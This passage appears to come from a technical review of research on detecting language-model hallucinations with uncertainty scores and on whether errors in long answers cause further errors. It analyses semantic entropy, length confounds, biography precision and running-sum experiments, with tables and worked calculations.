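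Not every score was inflated. For Llama, the average AUROC of perplexity and semantic entropy hardly changed under the judge, and that of length-normalised entropy rose from 0.547 to 0.617. Putting five example answers in the prompt also narrowed most of the gaps, probably because the models then wrote short answers in the style of the references.

In the paper's comparison, ROUGE did better than BERTScore, BLEU, SummaC and UniEval at separating the answers the judge marked correct from those it marked incorrect, with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. Part of the problem may therefore be the fixed threshold of 0.3, which penalises long answers, rather than the score itself.

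The criticism applies directly to the 2023 results for semantic entropy but not to the 2024 results, which already used GPT-4 as the judge. In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy scores 0.760 for Llama and 0.712 for Mistral when a judge labels the answers and the prompt contains no examples. Both scores are somewhat below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported.

### Answer length as a detector

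False answers in these experiments were longer on average than true ones, so the researchers tried using length to detect falsehoods. The next table shows the AUROC averaged over the three datasets, using the judge's labels and prompts with five examples.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
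| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| eRank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of the samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |

The best length measure beats EigenScore and eRank for both models. It doesn't beat semantic entropy on average for either model, although it does by 0.007 in one of the six model-dataset combinations. The length measure that works best for Llama is the worst of all the scores for Mistral, so a user would need labelled answers to know which length measure to trust.

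Some detectors may measure little besides length. EigenScore's correlation with length is 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers doesn't change whether the answers are true, but after four repetitions the AUROC on NQ-Open, with ROUGE labels, rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

*The Illusion of Progress* suggests that false answers tend to be longer because models elaborate to stay coherent and because early errors lead to more errors, but it doesn't test either explanation. A simpler explanation for part of the effect may be that the judge counts refusals as hallucinations, and a sentence declining to answer is longer than a one-word answer.

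### Other tasks and newer models

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks: short factual questions, long factual answers, questions about things that don't exist, and answers based on a supplied text. The best scores on one task were often mediocre on another. Rankings of the scores on two tasks, using the same model, agreed on only about 55% of pairs of scores, compared with 50% expected by chance. Rankings for two models on the same task agreed on 65% to 86% of pairs.

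Uncertainty measures were worst at detecting hallucinations when the answer had to be based on a supplied text. With Llama 2 13B, the best predictor in this setting was the answer's length in tokens (AUROC 0.75). The share of answers with a hallucination rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest. An answer was labeled as hallucinated if any part of it was, so length alone could produce this rise. If the longest answers were six times as long as the shortest, a constant hallucination risk per token would raise the share from 27% to 1 − 0.73⁶ = 85%. Within each fifth, length predicted hallucination barely better than chance (AUROC 0.54 to 0.57).

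Sequence probability kept an AUROC of at least 0.64 within every fifth for Mistral 7B, but fell to about chance or below for both Llama models. Averaged over all tasks and models, it was still among the better scores, and it needs only one answer. Detectors that learn typical internal activations and flag unusual ones were among the worst. This may be because a false answer is an ordinary output of the model and need not produce unusual activations.

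This comparison used models from 2023 because its only dataset with human labels contains answers from those models. Newer studies have also avoided reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. For example, *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B with its reasoning switched off.

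Uncertainty is harder to measure when a model reasons before answering. Many chains of thought can lead to the same answer, so the answer's probability is a sum over all of them, and the probability of one written chain is a poor guide to it. Semantic entropy can still be computed from the final answers, but ten samples with 5,000 tokens of reasoning each require generating 50,000 tokens per question.

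### Ambiguous questions

Tomov and colleagues tested their theory on questions with several correct answers, using Wikipedia counts as the true distribution of answers. They measured how often a score ranks two questions correctly by epistemic uncertainty, so 0.5 is again chance. Across six models, semantic entropy got 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, where they assume one correct answer per question. On their two ambiguous datasets, it fell to 0.52 to 0.59 and 0.57 to 0.67. The three-model ensemble fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50 and 0.59. Its members can disagree because each favours a different correct answer.

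These near-random results concern the gap between the model's probabilities and Wikipedia's, not the frequency of false answers. A model that always answers "Elsa" fails by this measure. Staliūnaitė and colleagues studied wrong answers instead and found that the signal was weaker on ambiguous questions but still had some use. Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 1 if discarding the most uncertain answers improves accuracy as much as discarding the wrong ones first, and 0 if it helps no more than discarding answers at random.

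For Qwen3-14B, semantic entropy scored 0.64 on TriviaQA and 0.42 on AmbigQA, where more than half the questions are ambiguous. Plain sequence probability scored higher on both, at 0.74 and 0.48. The datasets also differ in difficulty, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers separated questions by ambiguity, with the error rate rising steeply with semantic entropy on clear questions and only slightly on ambiguous ones.

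They then trained a classifier to recognise ambiguous questions and used its output to adjust the predicted chance of error. One example asks how many levels Pac-Man has. Both 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty stops rising) are acceptable. Their system predicted a 74% chance of error from semantic entropy alone and 0% after the adjustment. Across all of AmbigQA, the adjustment raised semantic entropy's score from 0.42 to 0.51.

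The gain may not come mainly from knowing which questions are ambiguous. On TriviaQA, the classifier's guesses raised semantic entropy's score from 0.64 to 0.76, but the actual ambiguity labels raised it only to 0.67. With another measure, the guesses raised the score from 0.20 to 0.57 and the actual labels left it unchanged. The classifier takes uncertainty scores as input, so its guesses probably carry other information about errors. For these two datasets, the researchers also chose their settings using the same questions they report results on, which they acknowledge may make the results look too good.

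### Falsehoods that a model repeats

Semantic entropy, like token entropy, is zero if a model always gives the same false answer, such as Paris for Ada Lovelace's birthplace, because all ten samples form one cluster. The von Neumann entropy is also zero if identical answers have a similarity of 1 in the matrix. More samples would not change either value, because they would all give the same answer.

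Such errors limit any detector that relies on disagreement between samples. Suppose a model repeats 40% of its false answers in every sample. These answers get the lowest possible disagreement score, so at best they tie with true answers, and AUROC counts each tie as half. Even if the detector ranks the other 60% above every true answer, its AUROC cannot exceed 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They aim to detect only confabulations, which they define as false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and they exclude errors that a model has learned consistently from its training data. They still argue that confabulations are a main category of error, because semantic entropy did better than the classifier trained on internal activations, which could in principle detect every kind of error. That inference is weak, because the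 classifier had at most 400 training examples per dataset and may have been a poor detector.

The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* extends the objection to most current methods. It argues that these methods measure how much a model's answers agree with one another, not whether the answers are correct, and so could create a false sense of safety.

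Comparing different models can expose some repeated errors. If one model always answers "Paris" and two others always answer "London", each model's answers have zero entropy, but the mutual information between model and answer is 0.64 nats. If all three learned the same mistake from similar training data, the mutual information is zero.

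## Are later statements less accurate, and does one error cause the next?

False answers in the detection experiments were longer on average than true ones, possibly because early errors lead to later ones (error propagation). The chance of error can also rise during an answer for at least two other reasons. The model can use up its more certain facts and be left with less certain ones towards the end (facts exhaustion), and a long context gives it more text to take into account, which can cause mistakes even if all of that text is true.

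Each cause calls for a different remedy. Correcting an early error improves later statements only if errors propagate. If the long context is the cause, shortening the text the model has to process helps. If the cause is facts exhaustion, meaning the model has run out of facts it knows about the topic, the answer should end sooner or the model should look facts up.

### A rising hazard without error propagation

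Suppose a model makes five claims about Ada Lovelace, with confidence 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 in that order. If the model is well calibrated and the errors are independent, the hazard at each claim is 1 minus the confidence.

| Claim | Confidence | Hazard | Expected share of false claims so far | Chance of no error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 2% | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 5% | 3.5% | 93.1% |
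| 3 | 0.90 | 10% | 5.7% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 20% | 9.3% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 30% | 13.4% | 46.9% |

The hazard rises from 2% at the first claim to 30% at the fifth, but no error causes another. The fifth claim has a 30% chance of being false whether or not the first is false. If the claims came in the reverse order, the hazard would fall from 30% to 2%, but the expected share of false claims in the full answer would still be 13.4%.

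An experiment can therefore show why the hazard rises only if it changes one thing at a time, such as the truth of the earlier text, its length or the supply of facts.

### Precision in longer biographies

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. An automated checker compared each claim with a Wikipedia page, then searched Google for any claim the page did not support. Factual precision was 94.5% at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 subjects other than people, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell less, from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

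These averages understate the change, because the average for a 500-word biography includes its more accurate opening. If longer biographies begin as accurately as shorter ones and spread their claims evenly, the second hundred words have a precision of 2 × 92.2 − 94.5 = 89.9%. The same calculation gives 89.4% for the last three hundred. The hazard would then almost double after the first hundred words, from 5.5% to about 10%, and barely change afterwards.

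The checker agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 786 claims. Its mistakes could create a trend only if their rate varied with length. This might happen because the checker counts a claim as an error when it finds no support, and support is harder to find for obscure details. If those details come late in a biography, some of the measured decline could come from true claims that the checker could not confirm.

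### Testing the causes in biographies

To test for error propagation, Zhao and colleagues turned each biography into a series of 0s for supported claims and 1s for unsupported ones. They then computed the correlation between claims k places apart:

rₖ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the value for claim t and x̄ is the average for that biography. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero at longer distances.

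With an average error rate of 10%, a correlation of 0.1 means that the hazard is 19% after a false claim and 9% after a true one. These rates raise the hazard in the earlier two-state chain from 9% to 10% within a few claims, where it stays. This one-point rise is too small to explain a four-point fall in precision. Some of the correlation may come from splitting one mistake into several claims. For example, a sentence that credits an actor with the wrong film can produce a false title, a false year and a false role.

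In a second test, the researchers falsified the first sentence and had the model continue from it. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The table compares the precision of the resulting biographies with that of the originals.

| Opening | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
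| Falsified | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The false opening had almost no effect on what followed. But the change was mild, since 83% of the claims in the falsified sentences were still supported. A wrong birthday is also barely relevant to the films an actor made. A false profession or nationality might have affected more of the later claims.

To test for an effect of long context, Zhao and colleagues asked for two sections and checked only the second, which covered the person's career and was always about 200 words long. Lengthening a first section on early life from 100 to about 400 words changed the precision of the career section from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the first section was about personal life, precision rose from 92.5% to 92.8%.

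These contexts were short. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, by contrast, longer lists in the prompt caused most of the drop in a model's accuracy at calculation. The comparison also depends on what counts as an error. *Lost in Stories* (2026) counted contradictions in stories of up to several thousand words and found that their number grew roughly in proportion to length. This implies a fairly constant rate per word, even though later sentences have more earlier ones to contradict.

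To test facts exhaustion, Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of covering the same pair of topics. In the first, the model wrote a separate 400-word answer on each topic. In the second, it wrote 200 words on each topic in a single answer, with the topics in both orders. The two conditions contained equal amounts of text on each topic, but the first required the model to go deeper into a topic without a break.

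Switching topics raised precision from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career, and from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life. In both cases, the error rate fell by about a sixth.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause. Their results fit this conclusion, but they never measured how sure the model was of each fact. Changing the topic could also have helped by stopping errors that spread only within a topic. The experiment with false openings is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the changes to the openings were so mild.

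All of these experiments used the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o with greedy decoding, and those that tested causes used only biographies. A model with less information about a subject might run out of reliable facts much sooner, and one that searches the web might not run out at all.

### A similar pattern in image descriptions

Models that describe pictures also mention more nonexistent objects towards the end of their answers. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested three such models on 500 photographs. When the prompt already described part of the image and asked for other details, hallucinated objects appeared earlier in the answer, and earlier still when the prompt contained more sentences of description.

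The added sentences described real objects, so they did not introduce errors that could propagate. They made the context longer, but hallucinations also came earlier when the researchers cropped the image to about a third of its area, which adds no text. Both changes leave the model with fewer real objects to mention, so facts exhaustion could explain both results. However, the researchers measured position as a fraction of the answer's length, so an earlier average position does not by itself mean that a larger share of the objects was false.

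### When the prompt sets the order

A model cannot start with the facts it is most sure of when the user sets the order. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on prompts that each contained five questions about one of 600 Wikipedia topics. Accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth.

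This decline is much steeper than the one in GPT-4o's biographies, and the model's choice of facts cannot explain it. The later questions may have been harder, because a language model wrote the questions from each article and may have started with the best-known facts. Asking each question alone and comparing the results across the five positions would show whether the later ones were harder.

Errors also came in streaks. Accuracy fell from 45% at the start of the comparison to 24% after three wrong answers in a row. After four correct answers it was 57%, compared with a baseline of 30%. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as errors and successes reinforcing themselves.

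Streaks also arise when some topics are easier than others. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly on well-known topics and 20% on obscure ones, with half the topics of each kind and no influence between answers. Its overall accuracy is 45%. The chance of three wrong answers in a row is 0.3³ = 2.7% on a well-known topic and 0.8³ = 51.2% on an obscure one. After such a streak, the topic is therefore almost certainly obscure, and expected accuracy is

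(0.027 × 0.7 + 0.512 × 0.2) / (0.027 + 0.512) = 22.5%

This is close to the measured 24%, even though no error in the example causes another. The mix is realistic because half of the 600 topics came from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and half from the least-viewed. Combining 16 models of different ability adds to the effect.

Zhao and colleagues' correlation avoids much of this problem because it compares each claim with the average for the biography it appears in. Comparisons that pool claims from many answers need a similar correction. This applies to the evidence in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) that errors compound faster in larger models.

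### Defending a wrong answer

Early evidence for error propagation came from explanations rather than lists of facts. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues described models that gave a wrong answer and then justified it with further false statements. For example, a model that answers that 91 is prime might then claim that 7 does not divide it. The models could recognise such errors, so missing knowledge was not the only cause. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the study used short questions. An explanation also has to support the answer before it, whereas most sentences in a biography don't have to support earlier ones.

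Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, looked for a similar commitment inside a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model continued each of 61 prompts 20 times. For 27 of them, it produced at least two correct and at least two false continuations. For example, it completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with "Naypyidaw" (correct) and sometimes with "Yangon" (false). In most cases, the next-token distributions of correct and false continuations separated as soon as the model had written the first token.

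Akarlar then copied internal activations from one run into another, a technique called activation patching. Copying activations from a run with a false answer into one with a correct answer made the answer false in 87.5% of trials. Copying in the other direction corrected the false answer in only 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that a model starts hallucinating easily but has difficulty stopping.

The experiment is too small to settle this. The two percentages represent 21 and 8 successes, each out of 24 trials on eight prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the 33.3% runs from 18% to 53%. They are also the best results among 28 layers, and the averages over all layers were 68.5% and 16.0%.

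The asymmetry may also reflect which answers the model was already more likely to give. When Akarlar sampled the prompts again without a patch, only 10.4% of the answers were correct, so a patch that merely disturbed a correct run could often make it false. The control patches tested only the change from false to correct, so they don't rule this out.

Even if the result holds for larger models, it concerns a single claim. Once the model has written the first part of "Yangon", it will probably finish the name, but that does not show that its next sentence about Myanmar is more likely to be false.

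### Self-conditioning in long calculations

The clearest evidence that errors cause further errors comes from repetitive calculations. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained all the information needed, so missing knowledge could not explain the errors.

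To separate the effect of earlier errors from that of a long context, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. They measured accuracy at turn 100, so the history was equally long in every condition. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

The fall in accuracy means that models made more mistakes in looking up or adding numbers, and did not simply carry a wrong total forward. The researchers count an answer as correct if the model adds the new number properly to the total in its history, even if that total is wrong. For example, if the true total is 50, the history gives it as 40, and the next number is 7, an answer of 47 counts as correct.

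Long context separately reduced the accuracy of the smaller models, which were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history. Larger models largely avoided this drop, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was error-free. But these large models still showed self-conditioning, becoming less accurate as the planted errors increased.

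Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is a side effect of learning from examples in the prompt. A model that sees correct examples of a task continues with correct answers. If the examples are its own wrong answers, it is likely to continue with more wrong answers.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models thought before answering. At turn 100, they were about as accurate after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right result instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn started afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which is consistent with both explanations.

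Other remedies worked less well:

- Asking models without special training to reason step by step did not remove the effect.
- Asking models to check their earlier answers helped Gemma 3 at first. But the checks filled up its context, and accuracy then fell more sharply. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made mistakes in the checks.
- Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only if the latest total contains everything the next step needs.

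The running sum is artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of AI agents on more realistic tasks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, compared with 33% on an online shopping task and 48% on simulated household tasks. These figures are rough, because an agent can repeat a mistake for other reasons, such as never having had a workable plan.

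The paper's measurements of how many steps models can complete are now dated. In 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. By the earlier horizon formula, GPT-5's figure corresponds to an error rate of about 0.01% per step.

Newer models still do worse on longer tasks of other kinds. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D worlds in which one event sets off the next. GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.1 in the coding tool Claude Code, scored about one-fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell least when it used another coding tool, Codex CLI. The results don't show how much of the drop comes from early errors causing later ones and how much comes from longer sequences being harder to build.

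### When correcting the text makes things worse

If wrong answers in the history cause more wrong answers, replacing them with correct ones should help. It does help for the running sum, where the errors exist only in the history. An agent that books a venue or changes a database also leaves mistakes in the outside world, and correcting the history doesn't undo those.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through a planning task, after the agents had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from 319 such points. The researchers measured what share of the next two or three unfinished entries the new model got right.

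A truthful note that named the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for a neutral note of the same length. The researchers also rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, but left the wrong value in place. This lowered the share to 44%, compared with 50% for the original history.

Both changes showed the model the same correct value, so seeing it was not enough. The rewritten history may have hidden the fact that work remained. The note also differed in that it came from the user and appeared at the end. Even so, the results show that a visible error can be useful information, and that a history edited to look correct can lead to more errors than one that leaves the error visible.

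### Do errors spread only between dependent steps?

Errors may spread when a later step depends on an earlier one, which would reconcile these findings. A running total depends on the previous total, and an explanation depends on the answer it justifies, but the films in an actor's biography hardly depend on the actor's birthday.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) is a good test because it measures dependent and independent steps in the same text. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed 400 records in a row. For each record, it wrote a running count, copied a code and added two numbers. If a code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's own answers stayed in its context, and Serval scored each part separately.

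Serval replaced one count with a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. A reminder of the true count before every record returned the model to the correct count within two steps. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps of runs without planted errors or added text, so the altered line alone caused the lasting error.

The counting errors had little or no effect on the additions, which didn't use the counts. In another condition, Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, which disrupted the count so much that it was wrong on 5,072 of 8,000 lines. But the model made errors in the code or the sum on only 0.58% of the relevant steps, compared with 0.77% without the irrelevant text. On a second computer the two rates were also similar, although the uncertainty allowed for an increase of up to about 60%.

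In the same experiment, the hazard of missing a duplicate or reporting a false one rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. It still rose when Serval counted only steps with no previous error of any kind, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. These numbers are small, but a plausible reason for the rise is that later records have more earlier codes to be confused with, and some repeat a code from 150 or 300 steps before. For codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed no more duplicates in the second half than in the first.

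Another experiment contradicts the simple version of this explanation. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks with exactly one correct output. In one task, the model swaps A with T and C with G throughout a DNA sequence. Each correct letter depends only on the input, so an earlier mistake does not change what the model should write next.

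The researchers changed letters in the model's earlier output and had it rewrite a later letter. Adding mistakes made the later letter less likely to be correct, while correcting existing mistakes had a smaller, positive effect. The accuracy of the whole earlier output mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters. In GPT-4o's biographies, by contrast, only neighbouring claims showed a clear link.

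Length had a smaller effect of its own. Longer outputs were less accurate even when the accuracy of the earlier output was held constant, but 95% of this drop occurred within the first 67 letters. The sequences averaged only about 97 letters, so the result is weak evidence about answers of several thousand words.

Amit and colleagues also found that when 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next one was correct only about half the time. Unlike the experiment with altered letters, this comparison mixes easy and hard sequences. The scoring can also exaggerate the link between earlier and later errors. The researchers compare letters by position, so if a model leaves out one letter, every later letter is in the wrong place. With four equally common letters, only about one in four of those later letters would match by chance, even if the model translated them all correctly.

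The effect of the altered letters still needs an explanation, since the correct letters don't depend on one another. The model may use its earlier output as examples of the translation rule, as Sinha and colleagues propose for the running sum. It may also use that output to keep its place in the input, by matching what it has already written with the original sequence. Wrong letters would interfere with both uses. The additions in Serval's task require neither use, because each record contains its own two numbers and the model can ignore the count.

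On this view, errors spread when the model uses its earlier text to produce the next step, whether or not the correct answer depends on that text. When writing a biography, the model uses earlier sentences mainly to keep track of who the subject is and to avoid repetition, so one wrong date should cause few later errors. But confusing two people with the same name could make most of the later claims false.

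The amount of error may also matter. Zhao and colleagues falsified one sentence, whereas the experiments with sums and DNA could make much of the earlier text wrong. An experiment could distinguish the effect of the amount of error from that of the type of task by falsifying half the claims in the first 300 words of a biography, without changing whom it is about. If later precision stayed near 91%, the type of task would more likely explain why errors spread in calculations but not in biographies. If precision fell sharply, the original experiment probably planted too few errors to show the effect.

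## Can a model's own uncertainty reveal errors that follow a first error?

If one false claim makes the next more likely, a detector has to catch the later ones too. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti argues that a model's own uncertainty is a poor guide to these later errors. The uncertainty jumps at the first false claim and drops almost at once, while the model's disagreement with a stronger model lasts longer. Chakrabarti also concludes that larger models are less reliable because their errors compound faster.

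### Splitting the disagreement between two models

Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives to token x, and s(x) the probability that a stronger model gives to it after the same text. The basic quantity is the logarithm of their ratio:

δ(x) = ln p(x) − ln s(x)

It is positive for tokens that the first model rates higher than the stronger one does. Its average over the tokens the first model might write is the KL divergence, μ = Σ p(x) δ(x) = KL(p, s). To split the average of δ², write δ as μ + (δ − μ) and square it:

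Σ p δ² = μ² + 2μ · Σ p (δ − μ) + Σ p (δ − μ)²

The middle term is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. The last term is the variance of δ, so

average of δ² = KL(p, s)² + Var(δ)

Suppose a model gives Ada Lovelace's birthplace as London with probability 80% and Paris with 20%, and the stronger model gives 98% and 2%. Then δ is −0.20 for London and 2.30 for Paris, and its average, the KL divergence, is 0.30 nats. The squared KL divergence is 0.09 and the variance is 1.00, so their sum is 1.09.

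The variance can be high even when the model is almost certain. If the model gives London a probability of 99% and Paris 1%, and the stronger model gives Paris one chance in a million, the entropy is only 0.06 nats and the KL divergence 0.08, but the variance is 0.84. Chakrabarti calls this combination "precarious".

However, the variance doesn't detect errors that a model makes every time. A model that always writes "Paris" has a δ of 3.9 for that token. The squared KL divergence is 15.3, but the variance and the entropy are both zero because the model can produce no other token.

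### After the first false claim

Chakrabarti had Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters answer prompts from LongFact++, which call for long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude used web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported. Qwen3-14B was the stronger model. The table shows how three quantities changed around the first unsupported claim in answers from Qwen3-8B. The half-life is how long the spike takes to fall halfway to the later level.

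| Quantity (nats) | Just before | At the claim's first token | Later level | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.2 tokens |
| KL divergence from the stronger model | 0.29 | 1.19 | 0.38 | 2.8 tokens |
| Standard deviation of δ | 0.75 | 1.51 | 0.82 | 4.4 tokens |

Across the four models, the half-life was 0.2 to 0.9 tokens for entropy and 3.4 to 4.6 tokens for the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). With DeepSeek-V3 as the stronger model, the standard deviation still had a longer half-life on average, but only by about one token.

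These half-lives are too short to connect one claim with the next. In a later experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote about one claim every 30 tokens (8.5 claims in 256 tokens). By then, a spike with a half-life of 4.4 tokens has lost more than 99% of its height. The later levels don't support the argument either. Across the four models, entropy settled 11% to 45% above its earlier level, while the standard deviation settled 0% to 9% above its own.

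Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for first false claims. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. There were also almost four times as many follow-on claims (10,900) as first ones (2,858).

The way Chakrabarti computed semantic entropy could explain part of this drop. For each claim, a language model judged whether 25 other answers to the same prompt supported it, contradicted it or did neither, and the score was the entropy over these three outcomes. An answer that doesn't mention the claim counts as "neither". If 24 of the 25 answers don't mention a claim and one supports it, the score is 0.17 nats, whether the claim is true or false. Later claims may be more specific, so fewer of the other answers mention them.

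A detector also has to separate false claims from true ones, but this comparison covers only false claims. If semantic entropy falls as much for true claims later in an answer, it can still be higher for false claims than for true ones.

### Are larger models less reliable?

For the scaling claim, Chakrabarti fitted the error rate against a claim's relative position in the answer. The headline figures are relative rises from the start of the answer to the end, so the end rate is the starting rate multiplied by one plus the rise. The results below are for Qwen3 models on LongFact++. The end rates are approximate because the starting rates and the rises come from different fits.

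| Model | Error rate at the start | Relative rise | Error rate at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 |

Larger models have lower error rates at both the start and the end of the answer. Their error rates rise more in relative terms mainly because they start lower. In percentage points, the 32B model's error rate rises slightly less than the 1.7B model's.

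The paper's 39-fold increase in degradation comes from biographies, where the error rate rose by 5.8% of its starting value for Qwen3-1.7B and by 229.6% for Qwen3-32B. But the smaller model started with an error rate of 90.1%, which could not have risen by more than 11%. By the end, the smaller model was wrong about 95% of the time, compared with about 45% for the larger one.

A third dataset, WildHallucinations, supports the headline claim better. Its questions are about people and things that came up in real chatbot conversations. Qwen3-32B's error rate starts at 45.0% and ends at about 85%, close to Qwen3-1.7B's 88% and well above Qwen3-14B's 70%. This test used only 48 subjects, with one answer each. None of the three datasets shows why the error rate rises with position. The cause may again be facts exhaustion, the explanation that *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*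 gave for GPT-4o's biographies.

Chakrabarti's evidence for compounding comes from comparing claims that follow a false claim with claims that follow a true one, using only answers that contain both kinds.

| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
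| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The ratio rises with each increase in model size, but the difference between the two rates is almost constant from 1.7B parameters upwards. The ratio grows because the rate after a true claim falls.

In the earlier two-state chain, the 8B model's rates produce only a brief rise in the error rate. If the text before the first claim is correct, the chance of a false claim is 29% at the first claim, 35% at the second and 36% at the third, before levelling off at about 37%. But the same model's fitted error rate doubles over the answer, so something other than the influence of one claim on the next must cause most of that rise.

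The 21-point difference, like the earlier streaks of wrong answers, could arise because some topics are harder than others. If each claim has a 15% chance of being false in half of the answers and a 59% chance in the other half, a claim is false 29% of the time after a true claim and 50% of the time after a false one, which matches the measured rates. Restricting the comparison to mixed answers removes only part of this effect. For Qwen3-8B, it lowered the ratio from 2.85 to 1.71.

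A test with greedy decoding also fits poorly with the proposed mechanism, in which a random draw picks a bad token that then affects the rest of the answer. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, yet on a set of 32 prompts, the ratio was higher with it than with ordinary sampling for three of the four models that Chakrabarti tested both ways.

### Shrinking the variance

To test whether the variance causes later errors, Chakrabarti reduced it while the models were writing. The stronger model ran alongside and computed δ for every candidate token. When it strongly preferred a token that the first model underrated, the procedure replaced the first model's distribution for two tokens with

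q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp[−λ (δ(x) − μ)² + ν δ(x)]

The λ term penalises tokens whose δ is far from the average, and a search finds the λ that cuts the variance to a chosen fraction, such as half. The ν term then brings the average of δ back to μ.

For example, a model gives London, the correct answer, 70%, Oxford 20% and Paris 10%, and the stronger model gives them 90%, 9.5% and 0.5%. Halving the variance changes the model's probabilities to 55%, 42% and 3%. Paris becomes less likely, but so does London. The total chance of a wrong city rises from 30% to 45%, so the procedure does not simply reproduce the stronger model's answer.

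Chakrabarti describes the procedure as holding the KL divergence fixed, but it fixes only the average of the original δ. The new distribution's divergence from the stronger model is

KL(q, s) = μ + KL(q, p)

This is larger than μ whenever q differs from p. In the example it rises from 0.27 to 0.41 nats.

In six models from three families, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by between 35% and 74%. For Qwen3-8B it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%, and for OLMo-3-7B from 60.6% to 39.4%. The answers stayed the same length and contained nearly as many claims.

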